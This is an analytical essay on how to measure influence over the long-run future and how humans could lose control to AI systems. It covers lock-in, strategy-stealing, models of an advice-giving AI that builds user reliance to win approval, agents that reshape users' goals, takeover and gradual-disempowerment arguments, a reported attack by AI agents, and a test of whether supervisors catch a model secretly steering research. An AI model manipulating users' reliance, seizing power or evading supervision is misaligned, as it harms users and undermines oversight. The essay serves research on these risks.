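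Greaves is more worried about *complex cluelessness*, in which there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A donor who funds a clinic may save lives but may also weaken the pressure on the government to run its own clinics. Suppose Ann thinks the chance that the upstairs switch is down lies somewhere between 30% and 80%, and can't narrow it further. Setting her switch up instead of down would change the chance of light by anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points.

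One rule for such cases permits any option unless some alternative does better on every probability in the range, so it would let Ann set her switch either way. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* questions whether probabilities divide so sharply into plausible and implausible. If Ann finds figures near 80% more credible than figures near 30%, she has some reason to set her switch up. This seems right, but for effects centuries away there may be little to base such judgments of plausibility on. A forecaster could at least report an agent's long-run influence as a range, and hesitate to say that the agent is steering the future when the range runs from well below zero to well above it.

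### Optimisation power

Another way to detect steering is to look at how good the result is for the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed this formula:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as preferred as the actual one / all possible outcomes)

Suppose a school has 2,048 possible timetables and ends up with the one its head teacher ranks second. Two of the 2,048, or 1 in 1,024, are at least as good by her ranking, so the optimisation power is 10 bits. Optimisation power depends on what she wants and what she got, whereas empowerment depends on how many timetables she could bring about.

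Yudkowsky meant the figure to measure how surprising a result would be if nobody were aiming at it, and so how strongly it suggests that somebody was. A commenter objected that the second doesn't follow from the first without some idea of what an optimiser would achieve. If any competent head would have reached 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there wasn't one.

Agents can also score by luck under this formula. If Ann wants the light on but sets her switch blindly, she scores 1 bit when the light happens to be on and 0 when it is off, so she averages half a bit without steering the outcome. A pupil who shares the head's tastes in timetables scores 10 bits without doing anything. We could distinguish the pupil from the head by changing what each of them wants and seeing whether the timetable changes too.

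Choosing the space of possible outcomes is harder. If the school's list included two million more timetables that were useless, with every class in the same room, the score would rise from 10 bits to about 20 even though the head had done nothing more. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the simple count with a *default distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of 10 bits then means that the default had a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this well. A commenter replied that finding the right default is practically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and we need to know why before we can set the default. The same commenter imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that makes the world perfect and one that dispenses a taco. The first represents vastly more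 optimisation power.

The formula also uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to correct this by measuring how far each outcome's utility is above that of the worst one. But including an impossible catastrophe among the outcomes then pushes the agent's score towards zero, so the post leaves the problem open.

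We still need a way to divide the bits among several agents. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, optimised once, whereas Deep Blue had to optimise in every game. Scores for independent tasks add up, so the machine's total grows with every game it plays while the programmers' work stays the same. We could credit the machine, the programmers or both, but adding the two totals would count the same victories twice. An agent's score also depends on whether the default includes the other agents. If the deputy would have produced an equally good timetable in the head's absence, the head scores close to zero against a default that includes the deputy and 10 bits against one that doesn't.

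### Significance, persistence and contingency

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill assesses an action's long-term effect by its *significance* (how much value it adds while it lasts), its *persistence* (how long it lasts) and its *contingency* (how far it depended on the action rather than happening anyway). Multiplying the three gives the total difference the action made.

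Suppose a mayor opens a disused railway bridge to walkers. The bridge will stand for another 100 years and is worth 100 units a year, but her successor would have opened it five years later. Its contingency is therefore 5%, and the total is 100 × 100 × 0.05 = 500 units. Now suppose a landowner gives the town a small wood, with a covenant that protects it for 1,000 years. The wood is worth only 2 units a year, but nobody else would have saved it, so its contingency is 100% and the total is 2 × 1,000 × 1 = 2,000 units.

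| What counts | Mayor | Landowner |
|---|---|---|
| The first 50 years | 500 | 100 |
| All 1,000 years | 500 | 2,000 |
| All years, each counting 0.1% less than the one before | 499 | 1,265 |
| All years, each counting 1% less than the one before | 490 | 200 |

The mayor has more influence at any horizon shorter than 250 years, and at any discount rate above about 0.4%. So a claim about who has more influence over "the future" may depend on an unstated discount rate.

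Someone may discount later effects because they care less about later years or because they doubt the effects will last. Only the second reason belongs in a measure of influence. If the covenant has a 1% chance of failing each year, the landowner's expected total is 200 units, even for someone who cares equally about every century.

Accounting for contingency can also shrink an effect that seems total, such as that of preventing human extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe at around 50%. On these figures, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would mostly affect who is in charge here, and would raise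 the chance that any civilisation exists here by only about a quarter of a point.

### Lock-in

A common objection to trying to influence the distant future is that all effects other than extinction eventually disappear. To answer it, MacAskill looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future will be. These conditions closely resemble contingency, persistence and significance.

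The main candidates involve *lock-in*, in which a state of affairs is very unlikely to be reversed once reached. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards. For example, if eight constitutions were equally likely to govern the world in the long run and a war leaves only two, still equally likely, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1. This definition doesn't require anyone to have chosen the outcome. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. Someone who jogs the table permanently changes the winning number without choosing it.

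Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would let people lock in what they choose. A group could store a detailed set of values digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. AI systems built to pursue those values could then enforce them. If experience gradually changed the systems, the group could restart an original version and have it judge any difficult case. A majority vote among systems with slightly different histories could also remove most random errors. If five systems each err independently 10% of the time, the majority errs less than 1% of the time. This fails if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

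They think an institution of this kind could last for millions or even trillions of years if it also had unchallenged military and economic power. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that people will have learned to give AI systems the intended goals. Otherwise, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling, leaving humans with no institution of their own to preserve.

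MacAskill goes further and thinks this century is fairly likely to have lasting effects. He expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third by its end, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. For example, leaders might live indefinitely, or design the next generation to agree with them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them.

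He also describes how a government could extend a short hold on power, a process he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. A government secure for 10 years uses them to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government's chance of surviving all ten is 81%. Escape velocity therefore requires a government to become safer faster than new dangers appear, and so far no government has done this for long.

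### Competition and drift

In the past, rulers died, their children disagreed with them, inventions upset their economies and rivals conquered them. MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove each of these sources of change, so past instability is weak evidence that the future will be unstable too. His argument is reasonable, but an institution would last only if none of them returned, and some ways of preventing them have drawbacks. Finnveden and colleagues observe that humans seem to store their values in a mixture of habits and intuitions, which new experiences can shift. If AI systems are similar, an institution might have to stop them from learning certain things. It could even halt philosophy or technological progress, but a society that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

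Competition can erode a group's influence even if nobody attacks it or changes their values. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one grows 0.1% a year faster because it spends nothing on parks, holidays or the poor. After 1,000 years, the more generous group has 27% of the total, and after 5,000 it has less than 1%. The process stops if all the territory is taken and nobody can seize any more. MacAskill's easily defended star systems would therefore protect generous groups as well as ruthless ones, but the groups that grew fastest beforehand would have claimed most of the stars.

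Influence can also fade if everyone comes to hold similar values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that any institution willing to do enough philosophy might reach much the same values, whatever values it started with. The founders' values would then make little difference in the long run, even if their institution lasted forever.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Competition and drift prevail while many groups are still expanding and learning, but lock-in becomes plausible once one group dominates or the boundaries are fixed. The outcome may depend mostly on which group is ahead when the first period ends.

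### The choice transition

So far, most of the forces that shaped the world had no aim. Physics led to living things, evolution led to minds, and useful practices spread through cultures before anyone understood why they worked. For example, people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria. Even now, the world is hardly what people in the 1870s would have chosen for their great-great-grandchildren, although their actions helped produce it.

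A *choice transition* would be a shift from a future shaped mainly by such forces to one chosen by an agent or group of agents. These agents would have to foresee which new forces were likely to emerge, care about the long-run results, have enough power to affect them and coordinate well enough to use that power, but they wouldn't have to control everything. The ten bakers who all gave up butter could foresee the result and preferred to avoid it, but they had no way to act together. If they had made a binding agreement to keep using butter, the town would have gone through a small choice transition.

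A choice transition doesn't require a single ruler, since a democracy would qualify if its citizens understood the consequences of new technologies and could agree on how to handle them. The result could also be bad. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis warned that a few "Conditioners" might one day shape all later generations as they pleased, which would also be a choice transition.

A choice transition also differs from lock-in, because human extinction would settle the future without anyone choosing it, and a society could choose its path while keeping the option to change course. But a choice transition makes it possible to lock in values, because preserving them for a very long time requires something that can anticipate threats to them.

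AI could increase or decrease people's influence over the distant future. It could improve their forecasts and help them negotiate and enforce agreements. It could also make competition so efficient that firms and governments lose out if they spend anything on aims other than competing. One way to judge how far a transition to greater influence has gone is to ask how much the long-run outcome would change if people's considered preferences about it were different. For most of history, it would probably have changed very little.

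### The strategy-stealing assumption

If agents do come to choose the future, we would like to predict each agent's share of the influence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that AI systems with their own goals hold 1% of the world's resources and humans hold the other 99%. We might hope that humans would then have at least 99% of the influence over the long run.

He takes the argument for this from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. In it, the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI systems are, each of the 100 parties can expect 1% of the influence, so the humans can expect 99% in total. The groups are equally good if the *strategy-stealing assumption* holds, meaning that for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the long-run future, the humans have a corresponding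 strategy that works as well for them.

The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and use the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

The assumption is more plausible for flexible resources, such as money, computing power and capable allies, which can serve many goals. People who haven't decided what they want from the distant future can gather these now and decide later. Attainable-goal power is meant to measure this kind of advantage.

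Christiano expects the assumption to fail in several ways, and treats these failures as a guide to what people should work on. Humans can copy an AI system's plan only if they have AI systems that can carry out plans equally well for them, and it may be easier to build AI that pursues something simple to measure than AI that serves what people really want. An AI system might also survive a plague or poisoned atmosphere that would kill humans, so it could make threats that would be suicidal for people to imitate. It might be able to persuade people to change their minds but have goals that no argument could change.

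Other failures arise from how the parties deal with one another. Copies of an AI system with the same goal could cooperate easily, while the 99 human groups might use up much of their strength fighting each other. A party that cares less about catastrophe can take risks that the others won't, or demand concessions for not taking them. Taylor's argument applies to games in which the parties divide a fixed total, so it doesn't cover conflicts in which one party can destroy much of what everyone else wants.

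People also want things other than influence, such as comfortable lives now. Suppose humans start with 99% of resources and AI systems with 1%. If the AI systems reinvest everything and their resources grow by 6% a year, while humans consume more and their resources grow by 4%, the AI systems would catch up in about 240 years without deceiving or threatening anyone. A 99% share of resources today therefore predicts a 99% share of long-run influence only if both sides reinvest at similar rates. If people knowingly accept less influence in return for better lives, losing their share isn't clearly a mistake. However, later generations would live with the result and have no say in the choice.

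## Applying the measures to humans, institutions and AI systems

Christiano's 99% and 1% depend on putting humans on one side and AI systems on the other. This sorts minds by *substrate*, the material they run on. One could also sort them by their values or by their descent. Suppose that in 2090 four parties make all the decisions about a valley, and that its inhabitants today want to keep its forest. With made-up shares:

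| Party | Share of influence | Substrate | Wants to keep the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20% | Human | Yes |
| Otto | 30% | Human | No |
| Park-keeping program | 10% | Machine | Yes |
| Mining program | 40% | Machine | No |

Humans and machines each have 50% of the influence. Parties that share the present inhabitants' wish have 30%. All four parties learned the valley's culture, so if anything that learned it counts as a descendant of today's inhabitants, descendants have 100%.

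### Values or descent

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson groups minds by descent and argues that future human-level AI systems will be our descendants, not rival aliens. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever in them codes for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and thinks that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. Developers are now giving AI systems tendencies to value things like friendship, law and democracy, and those systems will tend to pass these tendencies on to the systems they help to build. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, however strange those descendants are. Hanson thinks it would be a mistake to keep everyone on Earth in case people living in space one day outnumber those on the ground, because there is no rival side to fear until somebody lives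 in space.

Hanson is right that people hand down more than DNA, but we have no reason to want something just because natural selection favours it. Natural selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, and few people feel obliged to do that. And if learning human culture is enough to make something a descendant, nearly any AI system that people build will qualify, including one that cares only about mining. The prediction that our descendants will control the future is then very likely to be true, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what will happen to the forest.

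In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that values are what matter. He points out that the people most worried about AI generally don't mind that AI minds run on silicon, and are happy to care about AI welfare. They fear powerful agents whose values would lead them to kill people or create a worthless future, and would also fear a human murderer with the same power. Hanson expects AI systems to be safer than these people fear, because people will design them to fit human social roles and the law will restrain them. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, since a system can do a job well without sharing its employer's values, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AI systems hold most of the hard power.

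Hanson's other argument is that human values will change a great deal even without AI. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he observes that values have changed faster when human capacities have grown faster, so older generations increasingly live alongside younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. He asks why we should fear AI systems more than our great-grandchildren. Carlsmith answers that if human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, even after careful reflection, that would be a reason to steer the future more.

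People often say they are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because almost any agent is glad of the process that gave it its values, even one that wants to maximise suffering. He suggests asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Hanson can't easily use this reply, though, because he denies that reasoning drove most of the change in values. Carlsmith is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people, and credits Hanson with noticing this discomfort.

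Anyone who sorts agents by values also has to say how much disagreement is acceptable. If Ines is disqualified because she wants to log a tenth of the forest and keep the rest, the share of influence held by people and programs with the right values falls from 30% to 10%. Carlsmith describes this difficulty in the next essay of the series. Some arguments about AI assume that a powerful agent with slightly wrong goals would create a worthless future. If so, many humans would also fail by one another's standards. Two people who both wanted to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree about the best kind, and many people want good things mainly for themselves and their families. On the strictest version of this view, reading a book could change someone enough to disqualify them, and people could trust only their present selves. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and thinks a great many humans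 would do far better than a misaligned machine.

Grouping agents by values still seems best for questions about control, because control depends on goals. Grouping them by substrate is much easier but can suggest alliances that don't exist. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay compared AI systems to clever people, who could together overpower everyone else but don't think of themselves as a side. Another commenter replied that this assumes many reliably aligned systems, and that without them the result may look much the same to us.

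AI systems' influence over a vote depends heavily on whether they vote independently or together. Suppose 40 AI systems and 60 people have one vote each, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. If everyone votes by coin toss, each voter has about an 8% chance of deciding the outcome. If the AI systems always vote together and the people still toss coins, the AI bloc decides the outcome in all but about one in ten million ballots. Real people's opinions are also correlated, which would weaken the bloc, but a 40% share of the votes is a poor guide to influence either way.

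### Whose goals the outcome follows

Many AI systems act on somebody's behalf, so their influence doesn't necessarily reduce that person's. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system used to reach it. Like a taxi passenger, a person can hand over every small decision and remain in control if she can still redirect the system. One way to check is to change the person's goals, then the system's, and see whose goals the outcome follows.

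Suppose Marta asks an AI agent to buy her a heat pump. She wants the cheap model, and the shop that runs the agent earns a commission on that model. The agent has a 10% chance of buying the quiet model instead. The table shows what happens if we change only one thing.

| What changes | Chance that the agent buys the quiet model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | – |
| Marta wants the quiet model | 90% | 80 points |
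| The shop's commission moves to the quiet model | 20% | 10 points |
| The agent's goal becomes selling the quiet model | 100% | 90 points |

The purchase follows Marta's wishes much more closely than the shop's. The last row describes an agent that has stopped working for her, so it does not show that the agent has more control than she does. Her wishes decide the purchase while the agent is loyal, but they would hardly matter if its goal changed. Changing Marta's wishes therefore measures the control she has now, and changing the agent's goal measures how much of that control depends on its loyalty. Whoever can reprogram the agent has power over her purchase, even if they never use it. If the shop can do so overnight, Marta is in much the same position as a passenger whose taxi company could withdraw the car.

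The goal we vary also has to be one that Marta cares about. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who can't cook and goes hungry despite a great harvest. Similarly, an agent that always buys the model Marta names may still fail her if her actual goal is a warm bedroom to sleep in.

### When the system shapes the goals

This test becomes less reliable if the agent also influences what Marta wants. Suppose the agent spends a year making remarks about heat pumps, and 60% of the customers who wanted the quiet model come to prefer the cheap one. Nobody changes in the other direction. The agent then buys what each customer asks for. Customers appear to have complete control if we change their wishes on the day of the purchase, because the outcome changes every time. But changing the wishes they had a year earlier changes their chance of getting the quiet model by only 40 percentage points,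 because 60% of those who first wanted it no longer ask for it.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this is a general problem with building AI to do what people intend. They criticize safety researchers for usually treating human intentions as if nothing outside the person affected them, when an assistant's recommendations help form the intentions it later serves. If a system's goal is for people to get what they want, the easiest way to achieve it may be to change what they want, even if the system doesn't seek power. In their simulations, truthful AI systems that never coerced anyone could still drastically change people's values, even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences on those values.

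Mitelut and colleagues claim that such systems converge on reducing human agency. This seems too strong, because a system's effect on agency depends on which intentions it serves. If developers reward a system for fulfilling the wishes a person started with, changing those wishes doesn't increase its reward. But the system would also ignore the person's good reasons for changing her mind. For example, Marta may have learned that the cheap model is almost as quiet.

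To tell these cases apart, we can change the shop's commission at the start of the year and see whether customers' wishes change too. If a commission on the quiet model would have led the agent to talk people out of the cheap one, the shop's goals are shaping its customers' goals. If the agent would have given the same advice, the facts about heat pumps more likely explain what customers want. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems must increasingly make such judgements about people's long-term agency, since people may be unable to, but a system that was shaping people's goals would then be judging its own influence on them.

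### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, mathematically examines the idea that an AI system that only gives advice is safe because people can ignore it. He keeps the person's goals fixed and lets her reliance on the advice grow. In his example, a driver at first checks an assistant's directions, then stops because they are usually right. A year later, she still chooses where to go but can't work out the route alone.

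Reliance, written ε, is the fraction of the time that she does what the advice says. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. After each round of advice, her reliance becomes

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, for example by flattering her, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε is how much further reliance can grow. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.271.

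Oberman defines power differently for the person and the adviser because we want to know what the person can still secure and how much the adviser could disrupt.

- The person's power is the value she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For a given goal, she chooses the plan that does best against the worst possible messages. Her power is the full list of these guaranteed values, one for every goal, so nobody has to assume which goals are likely.
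- The adviser's power is how far its messages could move events away from what would happen if she followed her usual habits without it. More exactly, it is the largest change they could make to the fraction of time she spends in any set of situations and actions, with later times counting for less. Changes for the worse count as much as changes for the better.

In his smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she would always do the hard task. When an adviser recommends the easy task, she does it a fraction ε of the time, so the adviser's power is ε and she can guarantee herself only 1 − ε per round. If the adviser always recommends the hard task instead, she is like the slave of a kindly master. She loses nothing in practice, but her guarantee is still 1 − ε because she couldn't fully resist if the adviser began recommending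 the easy task.

Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee, whatever her goal, and never reduces the adviser's power. This requires that the adviser can recommend anything she might have done on her own. For example, an adviser that wants her to do the hard task but can only recommend the easy one would do better if she ignored it.

He also proves that her loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where each round counts γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.9, she could get at most 10 in total, and the limit on her loss at 5% reliance (ε = 0.05) is 5. So the proof doesn't rule out a large loss from a little reliance over a long time.

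Whether an adviser will try to build reliance depends on its reward. Oberman assumes that it gets approval from the person in each round, and that her reliance adds αε to this approval because she second-guesses the answers less. A message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful, so it costs c in approval now. If she starts with no reliance and it doesn't fade, the message adds αη to her approval in every later round. It therefore pays if

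αη(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) > c

The sum in brackets is γ/(1 − γ), which gives γ > c/(αη + c).

With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, the threshold is 0.5. An adviser with γ = 0.45 always gives its most helpful answer. With γ = 0.55, it builds reliance for two rounds and then stops, because the gains shrink as reliance grows. With γ = 0.99, it continues until reliance is about 99%.

Keeping the relationship short can remove this incentive. Suppose η is 0.01, γ is 0.95, and her reliance returns to zero after each session. In a 15-round session, the adviser gains 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or 0.097, in later rounds from a reliance-building message in the first round, which is less than the 0.1 it loses by sending the message. In a 16-round session it gains 0.102, so the best strategy includes building reliance. If the relationship never resets, then under Oberman's formulas the adviser does this for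 64 rounds, until reliance reaches 47%.

A safety check at launch doesn't help much. Suppose a regulator confirms that the person ignores the adviser at first, then requires that no message move her further than her current reliance allows. Every message passes automatically, while her reliance keeps growing. A permanent cap on reliance limits how much of her guarantee she can lose, but it can't undo what the adviser has already done. If the cap is 5% and the adviser always recommends stepping into a bad situation that she can't leave, she has only an 8% chance of having avoided it after 50 rounds. Oberman's overall measure of disempowerment therefore adds the harm already done to the guarantee she has lost, and subtracts a credit if the adviser is helping.

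These results come from an assumed process with illustrative figures, so sixteen rounds has no special significance for a real chatbot. In the model, the person can't decide to rely on the adviser less. She also can't use its advice to form her own plan, as a driver might guess from a suggested turn that traffic is ahead and take a third route. Oberman shows that being able to do this would let her guarantee at least as much, so the model may overstate the loss. But it also leaves out changes in what she wants and the decline of skills she no longer practises, both of which could make her position worse.

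### What a takeover argument still has to show

Oberman's adviser wants only approval, whereas Bales considers AI systems that actively seize power and asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result. When power means domination, one party's gain is always another's loss. But the usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns their power *to* achieve things, which everyone can gain at once.

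The argument therefore also needs a reason for AI systems to seek power over people. They might do so to use people's labour or to stop them interfering. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone", in which the systems are strong enough to overpower people but could still gain from their work or be harmed by their resistance. Force would also have to serve the systems better than trade, although trade can give one side power over the other too.

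Alternatively, AI systems might take resources that people need. This could happen even if people were useless and harmless to them, but it requires goals so broad that no amount of resources is enough. For example, a system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might have a use for all the world's farmland, while one that has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute has little use for it. People could then lose their capacity to build good lives for themselves, which Bales calls *incapacitation*.

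People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People could still achieve most of what they want from day to day, but their share of influence over civilisation would be tiny.

Bales ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment:

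| Subject | Claims |
|---|---|
| Goals | Some AI systems will pursue goals. Some of these goals will be broad in scope. People won't control them well enough to make them compatible with human flourishing. The goals will give the systems reasons to seek power. |
| Ability | Some of these systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks. They will outnumber people. People will voluntarily give them substantial power. |
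| Circumstances | The Goldilocks zone exists. Force works better than peaceful cooperation. AI systems will seek power in ways that reduce other people's. |

If each of the ten claims had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 11%. This isn't the chance of disempowerment because, as Bales notes, disempowerment doesn't require all ten claims and wouldn't be certain even if they were all true. Taking resources, for example, doesn't require a Goldilocks zone.

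In 2024, Bales considered the arguments for the strongest claims speculative and the matter unsettled. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that developers can fail to control what their systems pursue, but much weaker evidence that the systems have goals broad enough to make them pursue everything.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. They think ordinary incentives could lead economies, cultures and states to stop serving human preferences, and that this wouldn't require a single transformative advance in AI.

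Suppose taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's revenue. If everyone stopped working, the government would lose most of its income, so it has a strong reason to keep workers content. Now suppose AI systems take over most of the work, and taxes on wages provide only 5% of revenue. Each citizen still has one vote, so their Penrose measures haven't changed. But a general strike would now cost the government only that 5%, so people have lost the influence they had when the government needed them to work.

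*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path to catastrophe in which AI displaces human workers until they can't afford basic necessities. Small disruptions gradually weaken society until a critical event triggers the catastrophe, so no single agent or event is responsible. Changing one firm's decision might make almost no difference, so someone looking for the agent that took people's influence might not find one.

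The loss can be relative or absolute. If the economy grows tenfold and people's income grows by half, their share of income falls by 85%, but they can still buy more than before if prices don't rise. The argument for catastrophe depends on an absolute loss at some point. A relative loss could lead to an absolute loss if, for example, AI-run companies became rich enough to outbid people for land and energy.

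*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for their shared assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. The criticism seems fair, even though Kulveit and colleagues don't rely on a sudden breakthrough. A twenty-year plateau would give people time to change tax systems and employment laws.

People who lose their jobs could also still live well if they own shares in AI companies or receive generous benefits funded by taxes on those companies. But governments would have to protect that income long after they stopped needing people's labour. Institutions could try to limit AI's influence the way Oberman's cap limits reliance. Oberman warns that this might not work at the scale of a civilisation, because the people who run those institutions use AI too.

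### Measuring disempowerment from AI use

According to Chin and colleagues, one of Kulveit and colleagues' proposals is to estimate how far people are losing power. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Oberman cites their study as evidence that people's deference to AI assistants can be measured.

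A study of this kind counts conversations that show certain patterns. To turn the count into a measure of control, we would need to know what the users would have done without the assistant, or with one that had different goals, and transcripts don't show this. Conversations also differ in their stakes. A user who changes one clause of a will on Claude's advice defers less than one who follows a dinner recipe exactly, but the change to the will may have consequences for decades.

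One could also measure the share of an organisation's work that AI systems lead. Suppose an AI company finds that its own model leads half of its research, under human supervision. If the company used the same model to rate the work, outside researchers would need to rate a sample themselves without seeing the model's ratings.

Even a perfectly accurate figure of 50% would measure how much of the work the model leads, not how much control it has. The company's managers could be in control even if the model led 100% of the work, as long as all of it changed when they changed their research priorities. The model could also have a great deal of influence while leading only 1% of the work, if that 1% determined how the company trained its next model. A rise in the figure would still matter, because more of the research would probably suffer if the model's goals differed from the company's. To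 test whether the managers would notice, the company could secretly instruct a copy of the model to steer a few projects towards a different goal, and see how often the supervisors caught it and corrected the work.
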